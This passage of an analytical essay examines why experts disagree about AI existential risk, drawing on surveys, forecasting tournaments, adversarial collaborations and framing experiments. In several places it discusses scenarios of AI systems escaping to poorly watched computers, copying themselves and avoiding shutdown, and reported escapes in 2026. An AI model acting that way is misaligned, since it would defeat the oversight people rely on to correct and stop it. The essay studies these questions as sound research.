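According to the models, the other four disagreements follow from the one about pace. They include whether guardrails can work and whether more capable AI is safer.

This part of the analysis is doubtful. AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. And if Yampolskiy came to expect slow progress, he could still argue that no method of verification gives complete certainty. Much of this dispute seems to be about how good control has to be. Taken literally, the two conclusions are also compatible, because people can manage a risk without being able to guarantee safety forever, as they do with air travel.

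How good control has to be depends largely on whether people can recover from failures, which is the issue behind the other two roots. Suppose that AI safeguards fail badly n times in a century, and that people have the same chance r of recovering each time, whatever happened before. Then

P(catastrophe) = 1 − rⁿ

If safeguards fail ten times and the chance of recovering from each failure is 99.999%, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.01%, which is roughly LeCun's estimate. If the chance of recovery is only 63%, the risk is 99%, which is Yampolskiy's. The two could therefore agree on how often safeguards will fail and still reach estimates as far apart as theirs. The inputs are invented, so the example doesn't show that different views about recovery explain the gap between their estimates.

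Field's off-switch statement doesn't cover recovery. LeCun's argument can hold even if people can't turn off every AI, as long as other systems can limit the damage. Someone who agreed with him could therefore reject the statement and still put the risk close to zero.

### Unworried for other reasons

A disagreement about causes isn't necessarily about control, so Koçak and colleagues examined what the guests' causal arguments were about. They had the models group each side's arguments by the mechanism they relied on, then sorted the mechanisms under five questions themselves.

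| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can AI become powerful enough to be decisive? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer AI's motives, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting by itself? | 12 | 16 |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | 16 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |

Engineering and control drew more optimistic arguments than any other question. It also drew 35 pessimistic arguments, the same number as the pace of progress. Pessimists raised control in their arguments about pace too. In 21 of those 35, they argued that technology in general is advancing faster than people's ability to manage it, or that self-improving AI will escape.

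Optimists gave a wider range of reasons. Ten speakers made the most common argument, that AI has no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Eight argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI. Five argued that AI won't seek power because it lacks the drives that evolution gave to humans. Only four relied mainly on oversight, shutdown procedures and similar safeguards.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely may still have no confidence that people could control it. If she gives it a 1% chance of ever existing, and catastrophe a 90% chance if it does, her overall estimate is 0.9%. She would count as unworried in a survey, although she agrees with the pessimists about control. The view that superintelligence is very unlikely was easier to defend in 2018, when the podcast began, than it is after eight years of rapid progress, so some guests may have dropped it.

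Other guests reject the whole discussion as unscientific. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable. He also finds them contradictory, because they involve a system capable of destroying the world but limited enough for a bug to derail it. In a separate interview, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific path to disaster in which a system finds security flaws, escapes to less closely watched computers, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men fundamentally disagree about whether such arguments can be tested and whether they make sense.

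Bareis and colleagues describe critics who go as far as Andreessen, dismissing even the possibility of AI beyond human control as scientifically unfounded. Bareis and colleagues themselves think nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. If they are right, the same is true of a confident prediction that people will always stay in control.

Survey answers also suggest that whether AGI will arrive is a separate source of disagreement. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and much less likely to dismiss it as too far away to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed considered AGI inevitable and 24% did not. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, while hype was the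 greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

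## Does a belief about control drive the estimate, and is that a bias?

Field's survey suggests that experts who worry about catastrophe also tend to doubt that people can control advanced AI. This pattern isn't a sign of bias, because the argument for catastrophe depends on whether people can control AI. Oversight is one of four safeguards in the survival stories, so anyone who loses confidence in it should raise their estimate of the risk, unless they become more confident in another safeguard.

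Even a perfect correlation between experts' beliefs about control and their estimates of catastrophe could arise without bias. It would appear if experts disagreed only about how likely people are to lose control of AI. If they also disagreed about how likely that loss is to end in catastrophe, the correlation would be weaker, but the experts would be no less biased.

### Two places where a bias could enter

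Feelings could distort the step from control to catastrophe, or they could distort the belief about control itself. The step is easier to check, because an expert's overall estimate should follow from three other beliefs. If L is the probability that people lose control, a is the probability of catastrophe if they do, and b is its probability if they don't, then

P(catastrophe) = L × a + (1 − L) × b

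A survey can ask for these three numbers and, separately, for the overall estimate. Suppose an expert answers 30%, 50% and 2%, and the formula gives about 16%. If she says 40% when asked directly, her stated beliefs leave about 24 points unexplained. Dread might explain the difference, but so might haste or a broader idea of catastrophe. The case for dread would be stronger if the unexplained part were consistently larger among experts who reported more dread.

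An expert can also be consistent but biased. Fear might lead her to put L at 70% when the evidence supports only 30%, even if her arithmetic is correct. To detect this, researchers have to change something that has no bearing on whether people can control AI, such as her mood, and see whether L changes. They need the same kind of test to detect false confidence. If letting engineers choose a chatbot's color scheme lowered their estimates of extinction, that would be a bias, because the choice doesn't affect the outcome. But an expert who raises L after reading about failed safeguards is learning from evidence.

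### What happens when the question mentions control

The closest thing to such an experiment on AI researchers is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. In the general question, the cause was "future AI advances". In the control question, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The deadline question was the general one with a limit of 100 years.

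| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Deadline | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate for the control question was twice that for the general question, even though the event in the control question can't be more likely. Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also extinction caused by AI advances. But AI advances could cause extinction while people remain in control, for example through a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

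Rounding explains much of the gap between the medians. Very few researchers answer between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The means are less sensitive to rounding, and they differ by 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5.5 points. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction, with means of 15.7% and 20.5% and the same two medians, although only about 150 people answered each question. Mentioning control therefore probably raises researchers' answers slightly.

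Much of the increase seems to come from people who already gave high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general question and 29 on the control question. Given the medians, the cutoff for the top quarter must have been between 19% and 24% on the general question and between 29% and 39% on the control question. Rounding could exaggerate this gap too, since 20% and 30% are also popular answers.

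The deadline question also describes a narrower event than the general question, but the researchers' answers to it were slightly lower, as logic requires. Respondents seem to have allowed for the narrower time frame but not for the narrower cause.

### Why a narrower event can seem more likely

The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this conjunction rule when a detail makes a story more convincing. They found the error among experts as well as lay people, whether the same people judged both events or different people judged one each.

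One of their experiments closely resembles the comparison between AI Impacts' questions. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about this error, the experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress, with 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension, and gave higher figures.

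A related effect, called unpacking, occurs when a description lists specific possibilities that a more general one leaves people to think of themselves. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked consumers about hypothetical insurance policies. They were willing to pay more for a policy covering hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for one covering it "for any reason", even though "any reason" includes every disease and accident. Someone who reads only "any reason" may not think of specific causes, such as a car crash.

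Similarly, a researcher asked about "future AI advances" has to imagine how AI might cause extinction, while the control question supplies one way. If this explains the gap, either answer could be the less accurate one. The control question may have made one scenario seem too likely, or people who answered the general question may have overlooked a real danger. An analyst in 1982 who hadn't considered an invasion of Poland could reasonably have raised her estimate of a diplomatic break after thinking of it. Nobody in the AI Impacts survey contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one of the questions.

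Some researchers may also have read the phrase "human inability to control" in the control question as assuming that people can't control AI. They would then have estimated the chance of catastrophe under that assumption, which should be higher than the overall chance. Suppose a researcher thought people had a 50% chance of losing control of AI, and that catastrophe was 10% likely if they did and impossible otherwise. She could truthfully answer 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one.

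Researchers could test these explanations on the survey's public data. People who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines have presumably already considered loss of control, so a reminder should affect their answers less. If the gap between the two questions is just as large in this group, forgetfulness is probably not the cause.

A shift of 3 points, or even 5.5, is tiny compared with the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates. The experiment changed only the wording of the question, not how much control people felt they had, so it can't show whether that feeling affects estimates.

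### Expecting unpredictable AI without expecting catastrophe

Doubts about control don't necessarily lead to a high estimate. When Grace and colleagues asked what leading AI systems would be like in 2043, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought the same about AI systems often behaving in ways that surprise people. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices.

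Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for, not what they want. Grace and colleagues found that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet the typical respondent put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

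The belief that most affects estimates of catastrophe may be that AI will seek power, which is narrower than the belief that AI is hard to control. Of the 11 traits that AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median rating below an even chance. An AI that people can't fully predict or understand may still be easy to switch off if it doesn't seek power. Many researchers could therefore expect AI to cause constant trouble but not catastrophe. If so, answers about power-seeking should predict estimates of extinction better than answers about surprising behavior do.

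### A little control over an algorithm

Experiments with ordinary forecasting software come closer to varying control itself. Three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People often avoid an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even though such algorithms consistently forecast better than people do. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only very limited changes.

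A little control thus made people much more likely to rely on the algorithm. An engineer who adjusts an AI model every day might likewise trust it more than her actual influence justifies. But the participants' control was real, and it helped them overcome a mistaken mistrust of the algorithm, so they used it more and forecast better. They also weren't AI experts, and choosing a forecasting tool is very different from estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

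If building AI gives people an inflated sense of control, researchers in industry should give lower estimates than academics. Grace and colleagues found no sign of this, since the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both groups. Field's few industry respondents were also no more confident in the off switch than the academics.

This evidence can't rule out overconfidence among developers. Because so many people answer exactly 5%, two groups can have the same median even if their opinions differ quite a lot. Industry researchers were also only 61% as common among respondents to the AI Impacts survey as among nonrespondents, and the most confident of them may have been the least interested in taking part. Many of the industry researchers who did respond may never have worked on the most advanced systems.

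Developers could also overrate their control even if they have no illusions about their personal influence. They know the safeguards they have built and the failures they have fixed, but not the failures nobody has found yet. An engineer who has solved every problem so far may conclude that she can solve the next one, which is reasonable only if it resembles the earlier ones.

### Personality and mood

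If lonely people gave higher estimates of catastrophe, that would be better evidence of bias than a correlation between those estimates and doubts about control, because loneliness has no bearing on whether an AI system will obey its operators.

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of the US public, found a pattern of this kind. People tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favorably if they were less lonely, more agreeable, less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) or more familiar with technology. Most participants disagreed that AI will take over the world.

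However, viewing AI unfavorably is different from thinking catastrophe is likely, and lonely people may have their own reasons for the unfavorable view. Someone with too little human company may worry that AI will replace some of what they have. That would be a real concern about AI's impact, but not a reason to think extinction more likely.

A study of 325 people came closer to measuring p(doom). Participants rated how plausible and probable they found several scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's capacity to deceive people depends on its intelligence. Among participants who said they knew about machine learning, these ratings were associated with the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Someone who often manipulates people may judge such scenarios differently because deception comes to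 mind more easily, which could bias her or make her unusually perceptive about deception.

Neither study was about AI experts, since self-reported knowledge of machine learning is much weaker evidence of expertise than published research on it. Experts have heard more of the arguments, so temperament may influence their views less. But temperament could also affect who becomes an expert on AI safety, if anxious people are more drawn to the subject.

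### From dread to the belief that AI is uncontrollable

Dread of AI may follow from doubts about control, much as Sjöberg argues that dread follows from perceived risk. But dread could also cause those doubts. People who fear an extreme event tend to keep thinking about how it might happen, and the scenarios they imagine can make it seem more likely. Someone who keeps worrying about an AI escaping will think of many ways safeguards could fail, but far fewer ways they could hold. Her belief that AI is uncontrollable would then be sincere and well argued, but partly caused by fear. Griffiths' finding that emotional wording mainly affects ratings of control and choice fits this explanation.

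If dread works this way, analysts will miss its effect when they use a common statistical method, which compares experts who share the same belief about control but feel different amounts of dread. Suppose calm experts give loss of control a 20% chance, frightened experts give it 60% only because they are frightened, and both groups think half of such losses would end in catastrophe. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 10% and 30%, and dread causes the whole gap. But experts with the same belief about control would give identical estimates, so an analyst comparing them would conclude that dread has no effect.

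Some doubt about control is justified whatever people feel. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An expert who becomes less confident in control for this reason is responding to evidence, even if she was already frightened. It is harder to say how far her confidence should fall, because people might find other ways to control AI and much more capable systems may behave differently.

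### A study that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary evidence, feelings and wording independently. Researchers could recruit published AI experts, give them all the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, and ask for L, a, b and the overall estimate. Before each expert answered, a computer would make four separate random choices.

| What varies | Possible versions | Expected effect on unbiased experts |
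|---|---|---|
| Evidence about control | A safeguard works or fails in a realistic test | L and the overall estimate change |
| Irrelevant sense of control | The expert adjusts an unrelated algorithm or only watches it run | None |
| Dread | A vivid or a dry account of the same scenario | None |
| Wording | The general question or the control question | The general question gets an answer at least as high |

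If people's estimates changed only in response to the evidence, their belief about control would be a legitimate premise. If adjusting an unrelated algorithm lowered L, or a vivid account raised it, feelings would be biasing the belief about control. If a vivid account raised the overall estimate but left L, a and b unchanged, dread would be affecting the last step, from those three values to the overall estimate.

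The answers would have to be probabilities. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) instead measures concern about losing control by how much people agree with various statements. Such answers can show whether a group has become more worried, but they can't be used in the formula for an overall estimate.

The study would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, each group needs about

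n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, σ was about 24 points, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about 370 people per group, and a 3-point effect about 1,000. With 22 people per group, as in Field's reading experiment, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect would be about 20 points.

The same participants can serve for all four comparisons, because half of them receive each version of everything that varies. About 740 experts would be enough to look for 5-point effects, far fewer than the 2,778 who took part in the AI Impacts survey. Asking everyone for an estimate both before and after would reduce the number further, but they may stick to their first figure to seem consistent.

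Such an experiment could show that feelings affect estimates, but not whether worried experts are too afraid or calm ones too confident. To find out, the researchers could also ask questions about control that will be settled within a year, such as whether a new safeguard will pass a certain test. If frightened experts predicted too many failures, dread would be the likelier source of error. If confident experts predicted too few, they would probably be overrating control.

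Reading a vivid text for ten minutes also can't reproduce the effects of years of dread. To study those, researchers could follow people from the start of their PhDs and ask every few months about their feelings, their work and their estimate of L, the probability that humanity loses control of AI. If dread regularly rose before L did, with no relevant news in between, fear would probably be driving the belief. Because the first answers would come before people had chosen an employer, the study could also show whether building AI makes people more confident that humanity will keep control, or whether people who are already confident choose to build it.

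## Do the two sides converge through argument or new evidence?

If two experts disagree about AI risk because they have seen different evidence, their estimates should move closer once they share it, and closer still once their short-term forecasts can be checked. If they disagree because of temperament or a fixed outlook, the gap should remain even then. Since 2022, researchers have tried paid debate, long moderated discussions and repeat surveys of the same people, and they can now compare some early forecasts with what happened.

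The two sides can keep disagreeing without either being unreasonable, because decisive evidence about forecasts for 2100 is rare. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who will have been right if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2100, the people who gave extinction a 3% chance or those who gave it 0.4%. Survival would only slightly favor the lower estimate, because both groups considered it very likely. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should end up only 50.7% confident in the lower one. Even if the estimates had been 20% and 0.12%, survival would raise that confidence only to about 56%.

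### Four months of paid persuasion

The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded participants for changing minds by giving cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. Ezra Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the median estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from before and after the debate.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
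|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts at the start | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Final forecasts | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by only about 18% in log-odds. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them.

Karger puts little weight even on this change. The usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't after months of discussion, and the experts may have been reacting to growing public attention to AI safety. According to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

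The debate was uneven. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organizers had spread efforts at persuasion too thinly across 59 questions. He made the most progress with a skeptic who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the skeptic began to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that the two never discussed.

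Other participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments instead of talking. One often waited more than a week for a reply, and another suspected that team loyalty made people stubborn. These problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. They point out that participants who argued most strongly for AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

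Both findings have more innocent explanations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start, so people could agree about 2024 and still reasonably disagree about 2100. People may misjudge others' opinions because of who they spend time with. McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype.

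Another result fits a fixed outlook better. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons, as one would expect if dread raises estimates. However, the estimates would also be correlated if participants disagreed about how fragile civilization is, which is a question of fact, or if some of them never write a probability below 1%.

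### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

In April and May 2023, the tournament's organizers tried again with an adversarial collaboration, which had fewer people and one main question. In this format, opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

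The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, chosen because the organizers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Each person had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and they also debated in an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

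Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent rule by machines wouldn't count if most people survived in comfort.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
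| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

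At the end, the lowest estimate among the concerned participants (2.4%) was still above the highest among the skeptics (2%). The organizers had left out people in the middle, so this gap isn't evidence that experts in general form two camps.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. All three were responding to new evidence about whether humanity as a whole can control AI, but that evidence came from the news, not from the skeptics. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth moved some probability to an AI takeover, which the definition of existential catastrophe didn't cover, and the sixth gave no reason.

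Rosenberg and colleagues weighed four possible reasons for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations about the more distant future, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

They found moderate evidence against poor engagement. At the end of the project, participants wrote the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists were very similar. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low risk and the speed of recent progress as an argument for high risk.

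The skeptics' summary did leave out an argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed out the omission when the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results. The skeptics argued the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. As with Bates's six steps, the choice between these descriptions can greatly change the estimate. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the argument about survival, so the skeptics may have missed it because they seldom heard it.

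### What could change their minds by 2030?

The participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe. The organizers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions, most of them about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Their estimate of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen follows from these two numbers and their overall estimate, by the same formula that linked loss of control to catastrophe.

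One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Karger said the skeptics gave this roughly a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen.

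Suppose a concerned participant is at 20% and gives the same finding a 50% chance. She would go up to 28% if it happened and down to 12% if it didn't. The skeptic, who is almost sure it won't happen, expects her to fall to about 12%. She expects the skeptic to rise to about 0.5% on average. Each expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, because anyone who expected that should have changed it already.

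When Rosenberg and colleagues made this kind of calculation with the real forecasts, the METR question narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. They concluded that different expectations for the years up to 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement.

Taken together, the evidence available by 2030 could close more than 5% of the gap. Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several of these events happened together, and they may have missed better questions. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever go above 1%.

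The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mainly about alignment and alignment research, although a long war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Many popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, made little difference to either group.

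People may also interpret the same event differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who already fears AI will imagine an alarming case when asked about a system that resists shutdown, while a skeptic will imagine one that only technically qualifies. LeCun reacted to the escapes of 2026 much like the skeptic, and saw no reason in them to doubt that people can control AI.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether other people like them would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to take such a change as a sign that their peers had seen important new evidence. In either case, a few people who change their minds early could persuade others to follow, or everyone could wait for someone else to change first.

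### The same danger at different times

Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial evidence that expectations about the more distant future matter to the disagreement. The groups almost agreed on whether AI will outperform people at most cognitive work this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%. They seem to differ mainly in when they expect the danger. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

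Timing can't be the only difference, though. If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk by 2100 would be almost 3%, over 20 times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. The rest of the gap must come from the milder disasters that the thousand-year question included, or from the skeptics expecting the risk to grow over time.

It's also unclear why the skeptics expect AI to match people at most cognitive work by 2100 but not to replace them as the main force in the world until 2450. Some argued that AI would need physical abilities too, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Others may have expected people to keep control of AI that outperformed them at most things.

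Part of the disagreement also directly concerns control. Rosenberg and colleagues list four questions on which the groups' expectations differed: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. AI's goals and society's response both affect whether people can keep AI under control. The difficulty of killing everyone is a separate question, because people could lose control completely and still survive on remote islands.

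Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, concluded that the skeptics only think things will take longer to go badly, and aren't confident that things will go well. The thousand-year forecasts support this, but the skeptics also argued that people will probably solve alignment and control. Time and control are hard to separate, because someone who expects AI to develop slowly will also expect more chances to make it safe.

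### Different starting points

The participants also disagreed about how to reason about the future. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see real examples.

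Rosenberg and colleagues interpret these differences as signs of a worldview that goes beyond AI. Two readers of the institute's announcement questioned this. One replied that the concerned group's reasoning reflects a worldview only if the group also trusts long arguments about other subjects, and that it might otherwise be special pleading for an idea its members are attached to. The other thought the group's position forced it to argue this way, since people who expect a break with the past have to explain why and cannot just point to history, as people who expect continuity can.

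The second explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the long arguments more reliable. The project can't settle the dispute because it covered only AI. Researchers could repeat the exercise with the same people on an unrelated topic, such as the long-term effects of gene editing, and check whether they still disagreed about how far to trust theory.

Feelings may also play a part. The reader who raised special pleading added that people who work on AI safety have a lot to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would lose much less by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is a reason to suspect bias, but nobody measured how much the participants' work meant to them. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from rational argument, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and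 from motives unrelated to the truth.

### A talk on extinction at Harvard

Arguments seem to have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then talked for about 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

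The average estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
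| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relationship with their familiarity with the subject. The estimates of those who knew more therefore can't have stayed steady just because they were already near the top of the scale. After everyone had gone through the same hour of argument, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more.

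A person who has already considered an argument has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. Experienced participants in the tournament and the collaboration may therefore have changed their estimates only slightly because they had little left to learn from each other, or they may have stopped listening. The Harvard results fit either explanation.

The Harvard study is weak evidence about argument in general. The audience was self-selected, the comparison covers only half of it, and the study had no control group. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after a persuasive talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just changed their mind might have decided they hadn't known much before.

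The size of the change is uncertain too, because people chose from seven ranges. Kestin and Soares treated everyone who chose 40% to 60% as 50%, and everyone who chose 60% to 80% as 70%, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

### The first forecasts come due

In September 2025, the tournament's organizers reported on the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

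| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which favors the experts' view of AI progress. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give a combined factor of about 65. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

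The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They may have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less so for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

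Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whether the worried or the unworried participants are better at judging the risk of extinction. The weak correlation may be due mainly to the questions. Many were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, and individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Someone could do well on such questions without being good at predicting a break with the past.

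The superforecasters' main reasons for expecting survival also depended little on their forecasts of AI progress. When the organizers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence will exist by 2070, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' unconditional estimate. A skeptic could therefore accept that she had badly underestimated AI progress and still think extinction very unlikely.

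### Progress since then

AI has continued to improve faster than many forecasters expected. The superforecasters' median date for AI's first Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems won gold in 2025, but none solved the hardest problem. In July 2026, several got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Forecasts for shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. But forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

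This progress weakens one of the skeptics' arguments from 2023, that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction. It does much less to weaken their argument that killing everyone is hard, or their expectation that people will solve the problem of control. Both groups already expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century, so much of the new evidence concerns something they agreed on.

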